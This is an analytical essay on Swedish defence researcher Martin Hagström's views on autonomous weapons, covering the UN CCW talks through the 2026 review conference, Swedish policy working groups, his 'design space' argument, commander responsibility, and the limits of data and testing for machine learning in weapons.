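# Martin Hagström on military machine learning, autonomous weapons and strategic stability

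## Martin Hagström and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Most people in the field use "autonomous weapon system" to mean a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. They still dispute the exact definition and have agreed on no binding rules. Martin Hagström, an engineer and Swedish defence researcher, has taken part in the debate around these talks since their first year, alongside lawyers, diplomats and campaigners.

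### An engineer at a defence research agency

Hagström is deputy research director at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, its Swedish acronym). Hagström's speaker profile on Navy Leaders, a naval conference site, lists a background in autonomous systems, navigation and control. Control here means the branch of engineering that keeps a machine on course despite wind, load or terrain. Hagström manages FOI's programme on unmanned vehicles and autonomous systems, which supports the research planning of the Swedish Armed Forces, and has also worked on the regulation of such systems.

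FOI is a government agency under the Ministry of Defence that does research largely on commission, mainly for the Armed Forces and the agency that buys their equipment. Its researchers therefore tend to ask what a weapon can reliably do, in which waters or weather, and with what crew training. FOI also studies how unmanned vehicles affect military command, as Nordic Defence Sector reported in *FOI Evaluates Autonomous Systems in Wargames*.

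Hagström's public writing on autonomous weapons is slight. Slides aside, the main texts would fill about a dozen pages:

- In a three-page summary of a talk from March 2016, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) printed in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), Hagström explained what engineers mean by "autonomous".
- Hagström (2016), in *Mördarrobotar eller vapen som kan fatta etiska beslut* ("Killer robots or weapons that can make ethical decisions"), a Swedish essay, asked for a clearer debate about who answers for a weapon's use.
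- At a United Nations side event in April 2018, Hagström spoke on the testing of autonomous weapons; the account comes from Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018).
- A seven-page chapter on military uses of machine learning followed in 2019, in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Amadae and Avin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*.
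- Hagström wrote the short part on technology in a Swedish working group's report to a Foreign Ministry advisory body, Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen's *Ett effektivt förbud mot dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (2021).
- Hagström (2025), in *On the challenges of research*, a set of slides for a naval technology conference, returned to the subject from the side of research planning.

FOI's own reports may well contain more. The texts also differ in how clearly they attribute views to Hagström. The 2018 remarks are a reporter's paraphrase. The ICRC held the 2016 meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Its general summary of the discussion therefore names no speakers, and only the signed summary printed after it can be attributed to Hagström.

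The 2019 chapter is about machine learning, which means statistical methods that find patterns in data and store them in a model. Engineers use it where no one can write the model by hand. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft, a nuclear plant, a railway or a weapon. The SIPRI volume as a whole is about strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or build up their arsenals.

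Hagström's 2025 slides show most clearly how his job shapes his thinking. He listed as challenges identifying the future military problem, explaining to military users why they need knowledge they do not have yet, and getting scientists to work on the right problem. In one example, trains have proved very difficult to automate safely and aircraft the least difficult, although in theory a train should be the easiest because it moves in one dimension, while a car moves in two and an aircraft in three. In another, a small underwater vehicle can hardly detect a fishing net and does not survive an encounter with one. In Hagström's account, engineers see automation as generic, but for anyone who has to use it, it is specific to its surroundings.

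FOI also has a legal role. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances, a check known as an Article 36 review. Sweden set up a body for such reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol. As the working group explained to Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen, FOI must notify that body of every project to study, develop, acquire or modify a weapon, and an FOI employee sits on it beside people from two ministries, the Armed Forces and the procurement agency. If a weapon fails the review, the body must call for a change of design, a restriction on use or a different weapon.

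Major Mikael Blomberg, who represented the Armed Forces in the same group, wrote that a general ban would be neither effective nor fit for its purpose, but also that weapons without meaningful human control have no military justification. A supporter of a treaty could fairly suspect that FOI's engineers see the matter from their client's side. In his contribution to the 2021 report, Hagström rejects today's technology as a basis for regulation but accepts that rules could require predictability, so his view doesn't fully match that of either supporters or opponents of a treaty.

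### The talks from 2014 to 2018

The CCW is a framework treaty, and its restrictions on particular weapons are in five protocols, including the one that banned blinding lasers in 1995. A rule on autonomous weapons would normally become a sixth protocol. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposed text.

The talks began as informal meetings of experts. At the first, in May 2014, the Red Cross delivered the statement published as *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2014). Two more meetings followed, in April 2015 and April 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (Digital Watch, *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2018), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group admits all interested states, UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered non-governmental organisations,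 as noted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of organisations that wants a ban. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2018), counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session.

Hagström appears only peripherally in this process. In November 2014 he sat on a Stockholm University panel, announced as *Can robots implement the Geneva Conventions?* (2014), with two members of the Armed Forces, a diplomat and a Red Cross lawyer.

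The Red Cross meeting of March 2016 was larger. Fourteen individual experts and representatives of twenty states met for two days in Versoix, just outside Geneva, a month before that year's CCW meeting. Hagström gave the opening talk of the first session. The ICRC listed him as one of three government experts from Sweden, with Daniel Nord of the Swedish mission in Geneva and Lieutenant Colonel Lars Olsson of the Armed Forces, who had also been on the Stockholm panel. The Red Cross meant the meeting to contribute to the CCW debate, but it convened the meeting itself, and the states did not negotiate there.

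Hagström also spoke on 10 April 2018 at a SIPRI side event in the Palais des Nations, the UN building in Geneva, during the same week as the governmental experts' session. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI moderated, and a legal adviser from the Red Cross and Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 spoke before Hagström. Digital Watch described Hagström as the manager of the Armed Forces' weapons research programme. Side events run alongside the official sessions and have no standing in them. None of these documents shows Hagström on Sweden's delegation to a CCW session.

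Between the two meetings Hagström had also reviewed the manuscript of *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, SIPRI's survey of the field. Boulanin (2017) thanked him and two other peer reviewers, Ludovic Righetti and Raj Madhavan. Righetti, a roboticist, had been a discussant at Versoix. The reviewers were not responsible for the survey's contents, so its findings are not evidence of what Hagström thinks.

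Boulanin wrote on the subject in 2017, moderated in 2018, edited the volume with Hagström's chapter in 2019, and then sat with him on two Swedish working groups. SIPRI's publications often agree with Hagström's, but the people who wrote them had been reading and correcting each other for years, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings.

### Two Swedish working groups

Sweden's policy on autonomous weapons became a subject of domestic debate around 2020. In February 2020 the foreign minister, Ann Linde, told parliament that Sweden would press for a ban. The government officially called for an effective ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems "that are incompatible with the requirements of international law". This wording leaves open whether the ban would cover any weapon that existing law doesn't already prohibit.

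The Foreign Ministry's advisory delegation on international law and disarmament had already commissioned a study in October 2019. Christer Ahlström, director of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, chaired a group of thirteen, including Hagström and two others from FOI. The rest came from the ministries, the Armed Forces, SIPRI, the Red Cross and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban. The group met six times but could not agree on the text, so Ahlström took sole responsibility for the study, *Dödliga autonoma vapensystem* ("Lethal autonomous weapon systems"), dated 25 May 2020.

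Ahlström concluded that existing law was sufficient in all essential respects. Russia, the United States and China, the states most active in developing military autonomy, saw no need for new law, and he doubted that rules could be effective without their participation. The chapter on technology uses Hagström's term *designrum*, "design space", for the range of conditions a system's model covers, and repeats his point that a machine becomes unpredictable outside it. Hagström or his FOI colleagues probably supplied that material, but the chapter is not separately signed, so it would be wrong to quote it as his.

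In November 2020 the ministry tried again with a new group of eleven, chaired by Eva Walder, a former disarmament ambassador. This time the instructions asked for a report that every member could support. The ministry appointed Hagström by name. The group met eight times and delivered its report in April 2021. All eleven members supported it, although they recorded that they had not agreed on every question. Each summary of background material, including Hagström's page on technology, commits only the member who wrote it.

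The group advised Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen that Sweden should first seek a political declaration and a code of conduct, and then a new CCW protocol containing either a ban or a clear set of restrictions. Sweden should look for another forum only if the CCW clearly no longer offered a way forward. On the content of a ban, the members argued that nobody can meaningfully monitor the spread of autonomy as a technology, so a treaty's duties, namely a clear chain of command and weapons whose behaviour people can predict, matter at least as much as its prohibitions. This argument is close to Hagström's own. His signature shows that he found a route towards regulation acceptable, but a consensus report is poor evidence of how strongly he favoured it.

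### From the pandemic to the review conference of 2026

Meanwhile, progress in Geneva was slow. In 2019 the governmental experts adopted eleven guiding principles, the first of which is that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. They then lost most of 2020 to the pandemic and quarrels over meeting formats. In 2023 the member states gave the group the more concrete task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed states to work on the same draft whether or not they wanted a treaty.

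That mandate ended with two sessions in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the opening of the second session. The chair told delegates that they had the room for thirty more hours and that he knew their positions well enough. Russia agreed to the rules of procedure on condition that non-governmental organisations made no accusations against states. The group adopted a report, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called heavily watered down.

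The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were against. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

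Løvold, whose organisation Lex International advocates a treaty, tracked changes to the wording through the last night. The majority first replaced "protocol", which would have meant a treaty text, with an "instrument" containing binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The title of his account makes his sympathies plain, but the news agencies report the same outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations under way by the end of 2026.

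People now disagree about whether the CCW is still a way forward, the test that Walder's group set for Sweden in 2021. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chair of the conference, told reporters that multilateral diplomacy could still deliver concrete results. Løvold thinks that states serious about rules will have to seek them elsewhere, and Reuters reported that some former military officials want governments at least to be ready for that.

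## What makes a weapon autonomous, and who is responsible for it

Hagström's two texts of 2016 and the first part of his 2019 chapter contain much the same argument. Laid out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. "Automatic" and "autonomous" machines differ in how complex people think they are, not in kind.
2. Every such machine calculates what to do from a model of its surroundings. The conditions that the model covers are its *design space*.
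3. Outside the design space, nobody can predict what the machine will do.
4. So no technical criterion separates acceptable automation from unacceptable autonomy.
5. Rules should therefore deal with reliability, development procedures, doctrine, training and use.

Hagström did not number these steps, and the last two come mainly from the 2016 texts.

### The autopilot and its design space

Weapons that run without an operator have existed for a long time. In the talk that the ICRC printed, Hagström gave the example of First World War aerial torpedoes, which were completely autonomous after launch, though few people would call them that now. He argued that people tend to call a technology automatic once it is familiar, and keep "autonomous" for new technology or for a machine that combines many automatic functions.

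The talk's main example is the aircraft autopilot. To hold a course, an autopilot needs a description of how the aircraft responds to its controls, such as climbing when the elevator turns up or swinging left or right when the rudder turns. Engineers write these relations as equations, together with the effects of gravity, wind and the Earth's rotation. They know that there will be gusts and that the load and the centre of gravity will shift, so they include such variations in the model, even though they can't know when a gust will come or how hard it will blow. When engineers say that an autonomous system can handle "unexpected" events, they mean events like these, which they knew could happen but couldn't predict in detail.

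In the chapter for Boulanin and colleagues, Hagström turned the example into a general scheme with four parts. Sensors measure physical conditions, which for an aircraft include air pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields. The system then uses its model to convert the readings into a "state", which includes its speed, altitude and direction. A "decision calculator" computes an action from the state, and actuators, such as the motors that move a rudder, carry it out. The action changes the aircraft's position or speed, and the loop repeats with new sensor readings. Hagström applied the scheme to drones, weapons and software that only advises people.

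The system uses the model both to interpret its sensor data and to choose a response. An error in the model can therefore go unnoticed, because the system may misread a situation and then choose a response that fits the misreading.

The third premise is sound if "unpredictable" means that engineers can no longer vouch for how a system will behave. Hagström wrote that a system's response outside its design space is unpredictable "by definition", and might turn out well or badly. An autopilot designed for gusts of up to 20 metres per second will very probably still fly the aircraft at 21, only a little worse, but its engineers no longer have grounds for vouching for it. The premise leaves open how large the design space is, whether the user can tell where it ends, and what happens when the system leaves it. Engineers can do something about the last of these. An airliner's autopilot typically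 disconnects when its sensors disagree, and the pilots take over. A missile has no pilot, but designers can give it a way to shut down or destroy itself, a measure that diplomats included in an earlier draft of the Geneva text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

The edge is harder to find with machine learning. Hagström distinguished explicit models, such as the autopilot's equations, from the implicit models that machine learning produces. Implicit models may be black boxes, meaning that people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot readily explain what happens in between.

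### Machines that "decide" and "learn"

Hagström objected to describing machines in human terms. He told the Versoix meeting that words such as "learning", "autonomy" and "decisions" mean something completely different when applied to machines, because computers compute, however amazing the results. He traced part of the fear of autonomous weapons to this vocabulary and part to fiction, from Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) to the *Terminator* films. In the Swedish essay, he conceded that human terms are common and often practical, but thought the debate would be clearer without them. His own diagram of the loop uses the word "decision", in quotation marks.

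The advice is good, but it doesn't remove the worry it targets. The sentence "the weapon decides whom to kill" can be restated without the human verb as "a calculation, run on sensor readings taken after the last human input, determines which person the weapon hits." Most people who were troubled by the first version will be troubled by the second, even though it contains nothing mental. Bruun (2024), in the SIPRI report *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described the problem in similarly dry terms. The weapon applies force when its sensors pick up something that matches a stored target profile, so the people who configure and deploy it will not necessarily know the exact target, place, time or circumstances.

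### Drawing the line by function

The fourth premise concerns only a line drawn in technical terms and does not rule out one drawn on some other basis. Hagström told the Versoix meeting that it was difficult to imagine a line "from a technical perspective", and in the essay he called a definition in technical terms probably unworkable. The law can also set a limit where the boundary is blurred. Speed limits work well enough, although driving at 51 kilometres an hour does not differ in kind from driving at 49. The ban on blinding lasers covers laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, without settling at what power a laser becomes a blinding weapon.

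Hagström replied to this by asking why the limit for the technology should fall exactly where we are today, and whether we might have passed it already. That is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a threshold of complexity, but it has much less force against a definition based on what the human does, like the one the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought to Versoix. The ICRC's working definition of an autonomous weapon system is any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The ICRC deliberately ignored the degree of autonomy, and its definition applied whether the manufacturer called the weapon "highly automated" or "fully autonomous". The ICRC could therefore accept Hagström's first premise in full and still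 specify which weapons it meant.

The Red Cross's definition is broad enough to cover missile defences that navies have used for decades and that many states regard as lawful. Some participants at Versoix thought it too broad for regulation. The Red Cross answered that it wanted to examine existing weapons to find out what keeps their use lawful, and that it had not meant the definition as a prohibition.

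Lieutenant Colonel Alan Schuller, a military lawyer at the US Naval War College who spoke in the same session, agreed with Hagström that the search for a line between automated and autonomous was futile. Military officers often divide a decision into four steps (observe, orient, decide and act), known as the OODA loop. Schuller instead asked which parts of this loop people have handed to a computer, and whether together they amount to handing over the decision to kill. If a human gives a machine a narrowly defined target and the machine finds and hits it, the human selected the target, even if the strike comes hours later. If nobody can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with the law of war, it is potentially "unlawfully autonomous".

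Schuller argued that a lower standard than "reasonably" would let people break the law and blame the computer, while a higher one would rule out all complex software, given the confusion of a battlefield. He would also allow machine learning in functions that have no bearing on legal compliance. Such functions may be hard to isolate. In the general discussion, a speaker described a ground robot with strict limits on its target but complete freedom to choose its route, which could do damage by driving through a village on the way.

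Schuller's test depends on the weapon, the user and the setting together, so it fits Hagström's view that an acceptable level of autonomy varies with the situation. But Schuller ends by judging whether particular weapons are legal, while Hagström ends by setting requirements for making and using them.

Ten years later the governmental experts in Geneva also chose a definition by function. Paragraph 25 of their report, adopted on 4 September 2026, covers weapons and technological components operating together that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair recorded that capability was the criterion. The group had considered and rejected wordings based on what a system was designed to do, which is the basis of the laser ban.

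He also explained a distinction that resembles Schuller's. The planners of an attack may choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, or they may specify only a class of targets and let the system determine which objects in that class to engage. A weapon that makes that choice stays within the definition. An earlier change to the draft is consistent with this. The chair had replaced "user" with "operator", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A commander who sets the parameters and then leaves the weapon alone would therefore not count as intervening.

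Aurel Sari found a new uncertainty in the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a military weather station whose data a missile battery may use but does not need in order to fire. The adopted text requires only that components operate together. In a network, different sensors may find the target on different days, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon, and states may have to review equipment that is not a weapon. The chair thought that the new words meant the same as the old ones. If Sari is right, the trouble with technical boundaries that Hagström described has moved from "autonomous" to "system". It also affects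 the second premise, because the design space of a network is hard to state when its parts keep changing.

A definition of this kind determines which weapons the rules cover, but not which of them are unacceptable. On that question, the drafts come close to Hagström's fifth premise. In the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS proposed prohibiting the use of a weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The group also proposed that states test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Under the proposal, a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through learning during use. Most of these measures are consistent with all five of Hagström's premises.

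The Red Cross's proposals go further, and they show that the fifth premise does not follow from the fourth. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The second rule is needed because other objects can change status. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon. Both rules separate acceptable from unacceptable weapons or uses, and neither depends on how complex the machine is. They have their own difficulties, but the continuity between automation and autonomy isn't one of them. The fifth premise is sound as a list of things that rules should include, but it doesn't justify leaving out further limits such as these.

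### The commander and the programmer

In the essay, Hagström called responsibility a core question of the debate. He argued that the commander, rather than the programmer, is responsible if an attack has unexpected or unwanted consequences, and gave two separate reasons.

One practical argument is that hundreds or thousands of people write the code of a fully automated weapon over a long time, and afterwards nobody can identify any one of them as its maker. People must therefore agree beforehand on how the weapon should work and in which situations someone may use it. Blaming an individual programmer is usually hopeless for this reason, but the developers may still be responsible as a group. Aircraft also have thousands of designers, and manufacturers and certifying authorities still answer for faulty aircraft. Hagström made the same comparison at Versoix, where he said that failures in complex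 systems seldom have a single cause and that this is why laws and standards govern their development.

The other reason is that in a military operation, the decision over life and death is the decision to use the weapon, and a responsible commander makes it. The commander must assess the risks and consequences of the attack, which requires a good understanding of the weapon. More complex weapons require more understanding. Whether the effects are lawful also depends on the situation, which the programmer, perhaps working years earlier, could not know. This is the better of the two reasons, and it explains why Hagström could set aside the question of whether machines decide, because on his account the decision that matters in law comes before the machine starts calculating.

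His third premise seems to create what philosophers call a responsibility gap. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not have foreseen. If nobody can foresee what a weapon does outside its design space, then the commander cannot fairly be held responsible for it in exactly the cases where things are most likely to go wrong, and neither can the programmer, who did not send the weapon there.

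Hagström did not reply to this objection in these texts, but he could reply that a commander who cannot foresee what the weapon will do outside its design space can still foresee that it might end up there. A commander who releases it anyway takes that risk knowingly and can fairly be held responsible for the choice, much as a driver is responsible for overtaking on a blind bend even without foreseeing the particular car coming the other way.

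The reply works only if the commander knows the limits of the design space and the surroundings. If the manufacturer or the testing agency described those limits wrongly, most of the blame belongs to them. An enemy may also deceive the weapon, a danger Hagström raised in the 2019 chapter, or the situation may change after launch with no way to recall the weapon. Some of these cases will be accidents for which no individual deserves punishment, and war crimes normally require intent or something close to it. The state can still owe compensation. For this reason, the December 2025 draft is wider than Hagström's answer. Under it, states, parties to a conflict and individuals all remain responsible throughout the weapon's life cycle, and none of them can transfer responsibility to a machine.

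### Phalanx and Patriot

Hagström's example of proper control is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. It has its own radar to track targets and a computer to aim and fire. The missiles arrive too fast for anyone to aim by hand, so the crew runs the gun in automatic mode. As Hagström described it in the volume by Boulanin and colleagues, the crew exercises control before switching the gun on, by following elaborate procedures to make sure that nothing nearby could be mistaken for an enemy target. He had told the Versoix meeting that there is a trade-off between control over a weapon's effects and the weapon's performance. The Phalanx procedures are a way around this trade-off, because the crew makes its judgements before the gun has to respond to a missile.

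A speaker at Versoix gave more detail on C-RAM, which uses a land-based version of the gun to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. The computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out the zones in which it will fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. The commander decides when to activate the system and can switch it off at any time. The speaker said there had been no incidents of collateral damage in 11 years. That is a good record if complete, but the ICRC's report gives no evidence for it beyond the speaker's statement.

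These arrangements suit a weapon that stays in one place, fires for short periods and shoots at fast objects flying towards it. People can check its surroundings, and the check is still valid when it fires. This is much less true of a weapon that circles over a large area for hours, looking for vehicles. The commander may have checked just as carefully, but the information becomes more outdated the longer the weapon flies.

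Even weapons with trained crews can hit the wrong targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, batteries of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing the three people aboard the two aircraft. Hagström gave such cases one sentence in the 2019 chapter, saying that automated modes had caused fatal accidents and referring readers to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). He was right, though, that people may find a system with many automated functions so hard to understand that they fail to control it even when they try.

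Everyone expects friendly aircraft over a war zone, as a kind of event, just as they expect gusts for the autopilot. A Phalanx crew can check its surroundings, but nobody can clear the sky around a Patriot battery, because its missiles reach far into airspace that the crew's own side is using. Another speaker at Versoix mentioned that Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence, had also occasionally misidentified friendly aircraft. The accidents count against the idea that good procedures before use are enough, and equally against the idea that a person at the console is enough. They also make commander responsibility look harsher than it does in the essay, because an officer with seconds to act has to rely mostly on the system's own description of the target.

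### What a legal review can ask for

The legal review under Article 36 matters a great deal if so much depends on what people know before they use a weapon. At the side event in April 2018, Hagström said that perfect predictability was impossible for autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch, he concluded that a review should include extensive testing and consider the competence of the operators. No state can prepare for every set of conditions, but it should at least understand what the weapon could do and make sure its operators are trained.

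A year later Hagström wrote that the behaviour and effects of weapons "must be predictable". The two statements are compatible only if "predictable" means predictable enough, and he did not say how predictable that is. Schuller's standard of reasonableness would provide a threshold, but reviewers and courts would have to decide case by case whether a weapon met it.

Richard Moyes, who spoke at the same event, wanted more from a review. He defined human control as the degree of direct human involvement in a weapon's behaviour, and argued that armed forces must make sure there are several ways to exercise it, so that they can easily assign accountability afterwards. Hagström might be satisfied with a well-trained operator who switches on a weapon and waits, but Moyes would also ask what that operator can still do. He admitted that people don't always have the accurate information about the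 timeframe, the environment and the objectives that control requires.

States are still divided over the same point. The drafts of 2025 and 2026 call for human judgement and control, but Türkiye declared on the last day of the September session that this should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Hagström's Phalanx crew would have enough control under either view. Moyes's demand for several avenues of control would bind Türkiye or Russia only if that country agreed to it.

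Netta Goussac, the Red Cross lawyer on the 2018 panel, urged states to begin legal reviews early in a weapon's development and to consider the contexts in which they would use it. The audience then pointed out that nobody can carry out a legal review in the middle of an operation, which limits all three speakers' proposals. Reviewers have to assume certain conditions, and the commander has to notice when the real ones are different.

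## Machine learning in weapons: data, testing and predictability

In the second half of his 2019 chapter, Hagström asked where machine learning would be useful to armed forces and what hindered its use. His answer depended on whether engineers could write the system's model themselves.

### Where learned models work better than equations

Hagström writes, in the volume by Boulanin and colleagues, that machine learning suits problems with plenty of data and no concise mathematical description. It had proved less useful for flight control, where engineers already have the autopilot's equations. It is well suited to target recognition, because nobody can write an equation for how a tank looks from every angle, in every light and when partly hidden, but someone with enough pictures of tanks can fit a statistical model to them.

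Hagström named three other uses. The first was anomaly detection, in which software learns what is normal and flags whatever departs from it. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and two other FOI colleagues of his, describes software that derives normal traffic from recorded ship movements, then alerts an operator to a vessel that crosses a sea lane or travels against the flow. The second was surveillance, because a drone can stay up for hours and send analysts a constant stream of images. The third was decision support, in which software analyses data and proposes courses of action.

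In these uses a person can check the output before anyone uses force, so a mistake does less damage than it would in a missile, if the person really checks. But some mistakes produce no output to check. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that a slow shift in movement patterns may never trigger an anomaly alarm, although it would worry an experienced analyst.

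A Swedish drone project closely follows Hagström's division between machine learning and conventional engineering, using machine learning only for the task that nobody has equations for. Scaleout, a company that grew out of Uppsala University, described the software in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). A small learned model finds vehicles in the camera image, and most of the rest is conventional engineering. The software calculates the distance to a vehicle from its known size and the camera's geometry, ranks the targets with a weighted formula, and steers with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that engineers have used for about a century. Single-frame position estimates were off by 0.5 to 5%, but a weighted average over many frames came within one or two metres of the target.

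Fighter aircraft are a harder case for the rule. The Swedish manufacturer Saab has let its own AI agent control a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios (Singsit, 2026, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). Saab had earlier flown an agent from the German company Helsing, and it wants the technology to advise pilots or steer unmanned aircraft flying alongside crewed ones (Sällström, 2026, *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*). Although the agent controls the aircraft, deciding where to fly in a long-range fight is a different problem from keeping the aircraft stable, because it depends on what the opponent does, which can't be calculated from an equation. The trials are stronger evidence against Hagström's caution about data than against the rule.

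### Data that nobody has recorded

A car company that lacks data can send out drivers and record what the sensors pick up. Hagström noted that for a new weapon, there are often no recordings and no practical way to make them. Developers can simulate the missing data, but the simulated data will contain only what the simulator models. A simulator that models snowfall but not freezing fog will produce no images of freezing fog, however many images it generates. Hagström concluded that where data are scarce and experiments impractical, machine learning "might not be a solution", except in applications not sensitive to this limitation.

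His FOI colleagues reached a similar view, though their agreement is hardly independent confirmation. Svenmarck and colleagues observed that armed forces often record exercises well for debriefing, but that the recordings may be of no use for machine learning. In network security, real traffic is often too sensitive to share, simulated traffic is often too unrealistic, and someone still has to label the attacks.

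They also described a more encouraging case, in which researchers placed dummy mines, rocks and other objects on the seabed at several sites and surveyed them by sonar from an underwater vehicle. A deep neural network, the type of model behind most recent progress in machine learning, found more of the mines than a traditional classifier did and raised fewer false alarms. Staged experiments can evidently fill a gap in the data, at least when the objects are stationary and the experimenters know which objects to include.

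Saab's flights suggest that simulators can fill larger gaps in data than Hagström's wording implies. Developers train agents for long-range air combat mainly in simulation because there are few recordings of real engagements, yet Saab's agent controlled a real aircraft. This is a favourable case for simulation because the physics of flight is well known. Test flights at home cannot show how the agent would fare against tactics missing from the simulator.

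The war in Ukraine has since produced recordings on a scale that nobody had in 2019. The company Enabled Intelligence is to train drone software on half a million hours of footage from the war, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. Lack of data is no longer much of an obstacle to recognising Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields. The footage is less useful to a navy trying to recognise an unfamiliar ship in Baltic ice, and it probably over-represents whatever drone operators chose to film.

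Even when recordings exist, armed forces may be unwilling to move them. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) describes how the company Scaleout addresses this with federated learning. Each unit trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes, which a server combines into a common model. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout has also joined with another company, AI Verse, to add synthetic data. Federated learning lets more units use the data they already have, but it adds no data on conditions that none of them has met. Synthetic data can cover such conditions if somebody thinks to include them.

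### What testing can establish

Hagström thought one reason weapons seldom used machine learning was probably that black boxes are hard to verify. Weapon developers work conservatively and test extensively, because a weapon in an unforeseen situation can kill the wrong people. If an autopilot misbehaves, engineers can look for the faulty term in its equations, but they can't do the same with a learned model. Svenmarck and colleagues count several hundred thousand parameters in a network that steers a car, and hardly any of them means anything by itself.

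Some learned models are easier to understand. The same paper mentions one that estimates a patient's risk of stroke from a short list of if-then rules, about as accurately as other methods. Researchers have not managed to recognise vehicles in images with such short lists. They can highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a result, which helps them find faults but doesn't prove that none remain.

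The remaining option is to test the weapon in trials. The following illustrative calculation is not Hagström's. If a weapon fails each trial independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that a weapon with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. This requires 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so the tester needs at least 2,995 trials. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is about three divided by the failure rate.

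| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years |

If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, instead of 3,000, to support the same claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A single successful demonstration rules out only failure rates above 95%.

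The same arithmetic applies to a weapon without machine learning, but its makers seldom have to rely on trials alone, because they can use equations to predict its performance in conditions between a few measured points. With a black box, they have much less basis for such predictions, and the test results hold only for conditions like those tested. Three thousand flights over one snowy field in January are barely independent of each other and provide little evidence about performance over a village in July.

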